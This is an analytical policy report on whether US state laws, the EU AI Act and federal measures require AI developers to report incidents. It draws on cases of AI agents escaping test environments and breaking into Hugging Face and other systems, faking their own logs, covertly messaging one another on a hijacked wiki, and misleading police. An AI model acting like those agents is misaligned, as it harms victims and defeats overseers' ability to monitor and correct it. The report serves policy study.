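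Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their technical reports, so the evidence about faked logs was not yet public. He may still be right because of the catastrophic-risk condition, but his answer is not a ruling. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and he has announced an investigation of the attack.

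A developer may also have to judge these conditions early. OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face on July 20. If that counts as discovery, a report would have been due by August 4, 22 days before the investigators published the findings that bear most directly on deception. OpenAI may have known more than the public did by then. But a company in doubt could decide that the conditions were not met, and the state would have no report it could use to check that decision.

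The other incidents of 2026 fit the definition less closely. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's model misled the police, but the deception part of the definition covers only deception of the developer. Mission Local writes that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Fischer and Presta concluded that, as of the end of November, no breakout had clearly met the definition.

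### A customer who steals data

The laws require even less for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Suppose a customer pays for access to a developer's model, tells it this is an authorized security test, and uses it to break into an insurance company and copy 3 million customer records. The model carries out most of the attack, while the customer approves each main step. Nobody is injured. The developer finds the whole attack in its logs a week later.

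The weights limb does not apply because the customer took the insurer's data, not the model's weights. The loss-of-control limb does not apply either, because it requires an injury and there was none. The deception limb requires the model to deceive its developer, but here the customer deceived the model.

The catastrophe limb does not apply either. The statutes count intangible property, so the stolen records might qualify, though the insurer still has its copies. Even if a court valued the loss at $300 a record, the total would be $900 million, which is below the threshold. A fall in the insurer's share price would not count, because the laws exclude lost equity value.

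A larger loss might still not require a report, because the cyberattack part of the definition of catastrophic risk covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, and this customer was supervising. The developer would have to report a $1.2 billion loss caused by an agent acting alone, but if a criminal had approved each step of the same attack, it could argue that it did not have to report. A prosecutor might reply that a model that ignores its safeguards has evaded its developer's control, but that argument is untested.

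Real cases may fall between the two. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people intervened at only a few decision points, and the statutes do not specify how much intervention is "meaningful".

An injury would not settle whether the developer must report, either. If the customer had attacked a hospital and one patient had died, the casualties would be far below the catastrophe threshold. The developer would then have to decide whether a model that obeys a criminal is out of control. If it decided that the model was not, it would owe no report, including the one due within 24 hours.

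A developer can therefore know that a customer is using its model for a serious crime and have no duty under these laws to tell the state. It can still do so voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it coordinated with authorities over the espionage campaign. The legislature's findings in SB 53 list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of advanced models, but the reporting requirement covers such hacking only when the damage is enormous and the attack runs mostly without human involvement.

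### California's reporting channel

California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), accepts confidential reports from developers and members of the public through a secure online portal, according to its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have used the portal, as could a researcher who noticed something wrong. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

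An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. An account as brief as OpenAI's notice of July 21 would probably have satisfied the law if it had also explained why OpenAI thought the event qualified.

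Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, once the state has designated one. Only New York requires a developer that does so to send the state a copy of each report.

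Even without an incident, large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This could give the state an earlier warning than an incident report. For example, if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from the agent behaviour that its staff noticed in May and June 2026, it would have had to send the state a summary.

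The requirement to summarise "any" assessment is weak because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying disclosure to risk assessments without setting minimum standards rewards companies for skipping them or doing them badly. SB 53 limits the problem to some extent by requiring a large developer to publish how it approaches internal risks and to comply with that plan, although the developer writes the plan itself.

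An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these internal-use assessments public, but late amendments required confidential summaries instead, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. The final law authorizes Cal OES to forward incident reports but not the summaries. Illinois's law has the same gap, while New York's office may share both. Arnold and Llerena think the restriction on sharing summaries makes little sense, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on a threat to national security.

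The public gets at most an annual summary of incidents. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports begin in 2028, and the first from Illinois is due by January 1, 2029. Few companies train models of this size, so if there are only one or two incidents in a year, Cal OES will struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved.

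### Why the threshold is so high

The explanation is partly political. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose an approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener based the new bill on the group's principle of "trust, but verify", according to his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

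Industry also had a part in the drafting. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group. The article says the resulting law traded away safety and liability provisions.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature said it wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This explains why the law covers only a few developers, but not why they are required to report so few events.

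After the Hugging Face attack, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report "every cybersecurity incident". That aim is reasonable, because large technology companies deal with security alerts constantly and a small state office could not do much with all of them. A test based on harm is also easy to apply, because a company usually knows whether somebody has been injured.

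But the legislature also wanted prompt reports so that authorities would know about "ongoing and emerging risks", as its findings state, and the threshold works against that aim. Arnold and Llerena object that a government will already know about most events that kill people or destroy property on a large scale, so reports of them add little. They propose that developers report thefts of model weights and losses of control even when no harm follows. They also argue that reports this short take so little work that the state can ask for more of them. Their argument is the stronger one for events such as the Hugging Face attack, which are rare, serious and hard for outsiders to see. A law could require reports of such events without requiring one for every security alert.

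GovAI wants reporting regimes to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Near misses are the larger gap in the state laws. The laws' definition of a critical safety incident already covers incidents inside a developer's own laboratory, but a near miss there counts only if the model deceived the developer and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

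Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Newsom's office defended the narrower law, and a spokesperson said it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which all concern who has to report. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the spokesperson's claim is true of only part of the law.

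### Proposals for change

In August 2026, OpenAI joined the calls for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before its own agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at another hearing in late October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

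New York may be able to expand its reporting requirements without a new statute. Its RAISE Act lets the office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional requirements, including information that developers would have to supply after a critical safety incident. The office could ask for much fuller reports than the short statement California accepts. It is less clear whether the office could also demand reports of events outside the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, and a developer that objected could ask a court to decide.

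## What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, five months before California's law took effect. The Act covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do. A single death can count as a serious incident, and so can an infringement of fundamental rights. But lawyers disagree about whether a break-in that hurts nobody counts, and about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

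### Two duties

Article 55 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as reproduced in the law firm activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. A provider is usually the company that developed the model. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states.

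The deadline is "without undue delay", with no number of days. Schwab and colleagues would call the duty incomplete for that reason.

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. The Act treats these products as dangerous because of what people use them for. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, is much more detailed than Article 55. The provider must report a serious incident to the product safety regulator of the country where it happened, within 15 days at most. If one company or group built both the system and the model underneath it, the report usually goes to the AI Office instead. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the causes. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures.

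Article 73's reporting duty has little practical effect yet. Its formal start date was August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the reporting duty itself in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Those dates must be right in practice, because a company cannot be required to report on high-risk systems before the law classifies any system as high-risk.

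Even after 2027, Article 73 will seldom apply to incidents like those of 2026, because an agent that writes software or takes a hacking test is not normally a high-risk system. The relevant duty for frontier developers is in Article 55.

### The definition of a serious incident

Both articles rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article from shortly before the Act became law, quotes in full. It counts an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system as serious if the result, "directly or indirectly", is one of these:

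- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are outcomes, so a near miss does not count.

The words "directly or indirectly" broaden the definition. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital and a patient died, the developer could not avoid reporting in the EU by arguing that the model had only obeyed its user, because it is enough that an incident involving the system indirectly led to the death. That argument might work under the state laws.

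The EU definition arguably also covers the hypothetical theft of insurance records, which the state laws do not clearly cover. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the records belonged to Europeans, the theft would probably involve an infringement of the obligations that protect that right. The definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, so the theft could qualify even if the developer argued that the criminal infringed those obligations and the AI system worked as intended.

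The word "serious" is harder to apply. The academic article raises the question of how to assess the threshold uniformly, and the Act gives no figure comparable to the $1 billion in the state laws. The European Commission (2025) addressed such questions in its September draft guidance on Article 73, but wrote that the guidance does not cover reports under Article 55. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, a year after the Act's deadline for issuing it. The same definition applies to both articles, so a developer could reasonably consult the guidance but could not rely on it.

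### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills in some of the missing detail by setting out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the Act. Its ninth commitment covers incidents, and the table compares the deadlines in that commitment with those in Article 73.

| Event | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
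|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code evidently follows Article 73 but adds a cybersecurity category, the only row in the table that does not correspond to a harm in Article 3(49). This category includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", in which an intruder, or the model itself, moves the weights out of secure storage.

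The Code gives developers more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, which seems odd given that the state laws allow only 24 hours when life is in imminent danger. It may take longer to find out whether a model contributed to a death than to find the model's traces on a server. But the Code sets no shorter deadline for ongoing danger.

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the event is enough. Halden, whose engineer matched the alert to the agent's activity on Monday, would have until Saturday to report a serious breach. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, 2026, so its deadline would have been July 25.

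OpenAI's security team had documented the Australian Medicare intrusion by August 12. If the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office by August 17 under the fixed reporting period, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. The wording of Article 55 does not limit the duty to incidents inside the EU. But Article 55 and the Code, like the state laws, do not require the company to tell the victim.

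The reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so under the Code, companies must also look for incidents. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies where to report problems.

### First, interim and final reports

The first report must cover seven points, as far as the company knows them:

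- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what material shows the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

This is far more than the "short and plain statement" California requires. A company that does not yet have some of the information must say in the report what is missing.

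Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which requires repairing the harm where possible and dealing with the underlying risk. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model. These may include data on near misses, which do not require reports of their own.

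The company writes the root-cause analysis itself. GovAI criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI voluntarily arranged an outside investigation.

### Who signed the Code, and what it binds them to

OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had also signed by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

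Article 55 still applies to Meta. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting form based on the ninth commitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

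The Code has little legal force. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus says such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, which would require regulators to treat a company as compliant until they showed otherwise. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal act and so give it general validity across the EU.

A signatory that reports a breach on the ninth day has missed the five-day limit it agreed to, but it has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission would still have to show that nine days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. Its case would be stronger because the company had accepted five days as workable.

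### Does an intrusion without injury count?

The argument that the Act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack has four premises:

1. Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents.
2. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to.
3. The attack led to none of the listed harms.
4. The Code and the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither can change the Act.

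Fischer and Presta make most of this argument. They say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the attack arguably caused none of the listed harms. They add that the Commission's guidelines, which do include cybersecurity breaches, are not binding.

Nobody seriously disputes that Article 55 is limited to serious incidents, but the definition of a serious incident is slightly more open to argument. The definition, in Article 3(49), refers to an AI "system", such as an agent with its tools, while Article 55 regulates models. The Commission could argue that the definition needs adapting because models have their own dangers, such as the theft of weights. But the Act's definitions apply throughout, and the legislators could have written a separate one for models. A court would need a good reason to add a fifth harm to the four listed in Article 3(49).

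It is unclear whether the attack caused any of the four harms, because only some of the facts are public. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and repair its systems, but without a figure for the cost it is hard to say whether the harm to property was serious. The agents also gained access to some internal datasets. If these contained personal data about Europeans, the attack might have infringed data protection obligations, in which case OpenAI would have had to report it. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported rogue attacks did not expose personal data, so developers would not have to report most of them on this ground.

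The premise about the Code is the strongest, because under the Code's own glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the Code. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline therefore applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. For example, a report on a breach that seriously damaged property would be due in five days instead of 15. The Code can also be read as a promise to report every serious breach, whether or not the Act requires it. Signatories probably understood it that way, since the text gives breaches the same status as deaths.

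A cautious company will follow the Commission's guidelines because the Commission enforces Article 55. But if a company refused and went to court, the judges would interpret the Act for themselves.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the article in support of a more doubtful view, but both positions leave a gap for intrusions that cause little damage. The Hugging Face incident is easier to bring under the Act than a typical intrusion because the agents reached internal data and credentials, and a model that OpenAI had already released was involved. If another developer's agent entered a server, took nothing and left, its developer could argue that there was nothing to report.

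The sceptics' reading of the text is better for an intrusion of that sort. The Commission can ask signatories to report it, and they probably should, but the Commission would have difficulty punishing a company that did not.

### Is a model covered while its developer is testing it?

Even if an intrusion causes serious harm, the developer may argue that the Act did not apply to the model that caused it. MLex (2026) describes an exemption for research, testing and development of AI systems and models that are not yet on the market. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Article 2(8) puts such work outside the Act's scope, and Article 3(63) excludes research models from the definition of a general-purpose model.

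TNW points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. This matters for the Hugging Face case because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

The exemption does not cover real-world testing, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose. The agents were operating on another company's live servers, but this may not count as real-world testing because OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face. According to MLex, it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a test environment.

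The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty." His objection is reasonable, because a developer may have only days to report an incident and so needs to know beforehand whether the duty applies.

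The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, support wider coverage. Recital 115 calls for a report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and recital 97 says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Signatories to the Code also commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Courts can use recitals to interpret unclear articles but not to override clear ones. A developer could also argue that these passages cover development only when the model later reaches the market.

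A simpler argument applies in the Hugging Face case. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, and Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a small share of the agents, but the definition of a serious incident includes indirect contributions. OpenAI would therefore have found it hard to rely on the exemption for the whole attack.

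The unreleased model might also count as a version of one already on the market. The Code's glossary treats several versions as one model for assessing risk, including the most advanced versions and those with few safeguards. That would cover many internal models, though probably not one a company had trained from scratch.

If an unreleased model acts alone, the wording of the exemption favours the developer. The opposing argument rests mainly on the Act's purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Lagodinsky thinks the law would need updating if the exemption does reach that far. Updating it would be safer, because developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them. US state laws seldom require a report when nobody is injured,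 so a break-in by such a model that injured nobody could go unreported in both the EU and the US.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. Neither has published the notification, and without its date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's July 25 deadline. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient. The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

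OpenAI filed another report, this one about its agents' takeover of a dormant German-language wiki. The agents used the wiki for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. TNW reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover and that OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, 2026, calling it misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted in ways their developer did not intend. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before they disclosed it.

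Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because the duty is to report without undue delay. Regnier said such documents were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

The wiki case fits the definition even less well than the Hugging Face attack. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. TNW concludes that such behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report at all.

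OpenAI's decision to file does not settle whether Article 55 required a report. A company in doubt has good reason to report, especially since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has made this clear. Outsiders had also already found the wiki event when OpenAI reported it. A better test of Article 55 would be an intrusion that only the developer knew about and that caused no injury or data theft. The developer's lawyers could then advise, with some justification, that it did not have to tell anyone.

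## What does the US federal government require?

In October 2026 the White House told AI developers that they must disclose incidents, but Congress has passed no law that requires it. The other federal measures are voluntary or never took effect, so federal law does not fill the gap left by the state laws and the EU.

| Measure | Date | Status | What developers would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | September 2024 | Proposed, never in force | Report regularly on development, security and test results |
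| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | Pledge by six companies | Adopt internal controls and accept outside audits |
| White House task force's statement | October 9, 2026 | Announced as compulsory | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm |
| Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | October 16, 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Prepare for, investigate and report control incidents |

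Congress has passed CIRCIA, a law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but on November 10 Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the law's detailed rule was still awaiting White House review.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The federal government came closest to requiring reports in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a reporting mandate for companies that develop frontier models or run large computing clusters. According to Insurance Journal, the companies would have reported on their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The red-teaming included tests of whether a model could assist a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. The proposal set the threshold for models at 10²⁶ computing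 operations, the figure California later adopted, and would have required reports every three months.

This information was due routinely, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Under the rule, officials would have learned that OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and perhaps how it isolated them. The rule set no deadline for reporting to the government that the agents had got out.

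The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from companies about industries that national defence depends on. President Biden had invoked the Act in an October 2023 executive order, which required developers of models that posed serious risks to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress because Congress had never enacted the duty. The Commerce Department never brought the proposed rule into force.

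### A pledge by six companies

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the government's "existing incident response doctrine" but did not require anyone to report incidents (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). In 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing for some frontier models (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The administration soon replaced that arrangement with an unpublished agreement on pre-release testing.

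On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face, White House officials met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government might review models before release. They had no plan to make the details public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

At the end of September, the same five companies and xAI signed a public promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after meeting Trump. Duball describes a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking. They are also to accept independent audits and have a board committee review reports on their controls.

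Duball's account of the plan does not mention a promise to report incidents to the government. The board committee could still help staff warnings reach a company's leaders sooner than they did at OpenAI in the summer, but warning the directors does not help an agency or business whose systems the agents have entered.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act on a broken public promise.

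### The statement of October 9

The White House's position hardened within two weeks. On October 9, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force gave a statement to the news site Axios. Trump had unveiled the task force days earlier. According to Aydogan, the task force described disclosing and fixing incidents as a national security obligation for AI companies, not a voluntary step.

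The task force appears to have meant this broadly. Hoefer writes that it is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting around a model's safeguards). A developer might therefore have to report a customer who tricked its model into helping copy an insurer's records, a case that the three state laws do not clearly cover.

As reported, though, the statement leaves much of a reporting duty unsettled. To report "immediately," a company needs to know what starts the clock. Hoefer finds at least three different clocks in a single case, the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

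The government also had no procedure for receiving the reports. At its first formal meeting, a few days after the statement, the task force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design one. His department, which runs the armed forces, buys AI systems but does not regulate the companies that make them. On November 3, Hoefer described the federal system as still under construction.

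### What the agencies ask developers to do

On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance that defines a control incident. It is the most detailed account so far of what the federal government wants from developers. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

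Much of the advice on preparation addresses the failures of the summer. Developers should limit agents to the access a task needs and, where possible, to approved network addresses. They should discard computing infrastructure after one use and close off places where agents could leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents had done for weeks on a shared server. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

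The agencies also advise against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Following this advice would change current practice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because their tests produce more data than people can read.

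Hoefer describes what the guidance asks for once something has gone wrong. In the invented case of Halden, whose agent used an old password to enter Brightwater's ordering system and delete 400 orders, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Halden stops the agent and preserves the evidence, including its transcript, the network records and the file that held the password, before anyone cleans up the test environment.
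2. It reconstructs what the agent did from tamper-resistant logs, which are records stored where neither the agent nor an employee can quietly alter them.
3. It looks for the root cause. The agent used a working password, but Halden also has to find out why the password was there and why a test environment had a route to a live system.
4. It writes an after-action report that sets out what happened, how the staff responded and what the company will change.
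5. It checks that the repaired environment contains the agent before it resumes the test.
6. It works with Brightwater on the damage, notifies the government and shares information with the public.

The second step matters more for AI agents than for most software. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a developer that trusts such logs may reconstruct events incorrectly. The fifth step would have made a difference at OpenAI, which resumed its cyber tests on July 7, two days after taking the compromised server offline and four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, once staff have told them the risks.

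Developers can also tell the three agencies about near misses. Halden could report the incident even if a monitoring program had stopped its agent before it got in, although no state law would require that report. The agencies might learn from several developers' reports that old passwords in test environments are a common weakness.

In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and say that some of the practices may apply only to the more severe ones. Until the agencies produce a common scale, two developers could have the same kind of break-in and one could reasonably decide it was too minor to mention to the government.

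They also recommend independent auditors. Johnson quotes critics who complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not hire established incident response firms. Those firms have more experience with break-ins but less with working out why an AI agent broke in, so a serious incident probably needs both kinds of investigator.

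Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the summer's failures came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. If so, the agencies' advice on preparation could prevent more harm than any report, but someone has to check whether developers follow it. Johnson writes that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, but developers have disclosed far fewer.

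### Could the White House enforce its statement?

A president can give orders to federal agencies, but an order to a private company normally needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Truman had cited national security, so calling disclosure a national security obligation does not by itself give a president the authority to require it.

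Aydogan reports that the October statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, and mentions no statute authorizing it. Unless the administration finds authority in existing law, the statement is closer to a strong request than a binding duty. It also fails the test that Schwab and colleagues propose, because it sets neither a fixed period nor a consequence.

The Defense Production Act is the most likely source of federal power to require such reports. It lets the president collect information by regulation or subpoena, and a person who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not repeal the Act. The administration would still have to issue a proper demand or regulation under it, and a company could argue in court that Congress meant the Act for surveys of factories and supplies, not for continuous reporting of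 software failures. Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

Without such a step, a developer that kept quiet would face mostly indirect consequences. The Justice Department could investigate the underlying break-in, but the main federal computer crime law punishes intentional access, and the developer could argue that nobody intended what its agent did. Lying to a federal official about an important fact is a crime, but a company that says nothing when nobody has asked has generally not lied. The government could require reporting in its contracts with AI companies and cancel the contract of any company that failed to report. It could also exclude an uncooperative company from meetings and future work, which might worry a large developer more than a $10,000 fine.

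This kind of pressure works best once a company's incident has become known, and has much less effect while only the company knows what its agent did. OpenAI was the only one that knew about the Medicare intrusion for weeks after documenting it.

### The case for speed and flexibility

The administration's main argument is about competition. Trump wrote in September that the United States led China in AI and that he would not "stifle Growth". His adviser David Sacks has said that other countries with advanced laboratories would not accept similar restrictions. This argument is stronger against rules that delay a model's release than against a reporting duty, because telling an agency that an AI agent has broken into a hospital takes a few hours of staff time and need not delay a release.

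The argument from flexibility is better. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, according to Duball. California's experience also supports the argument. The legislature wrote its definition of a critical safety incident in 2025, and a state official concluded the next year that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. Three months after the attack, the federal agencies published a definition that covers such attacks, while Congress would probably have taken much longer.

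However, a statute can also be flexible. Congress could require reporting and let an agency update the list of reportable events, so the duty to report would not depend on who was president. The Commerce Department's proposal shows the risk of having no statute.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offers another alternative to regulation: letting injured people sue. He told Congress that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Former President Barack Obama objected that the country does not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies this way. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. But victims have to know what happened before they can sue, so this alternative still depends on disclosure. Services Australia did not know that an agent had been inside its portal until OpenAI told it.

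### Bills in Congress

Duball described Congress as deadlocked over AI legislation at the end of September, with Trump opposed to a federal law. Several proposals would still create duties or institutions that the October measures lack.

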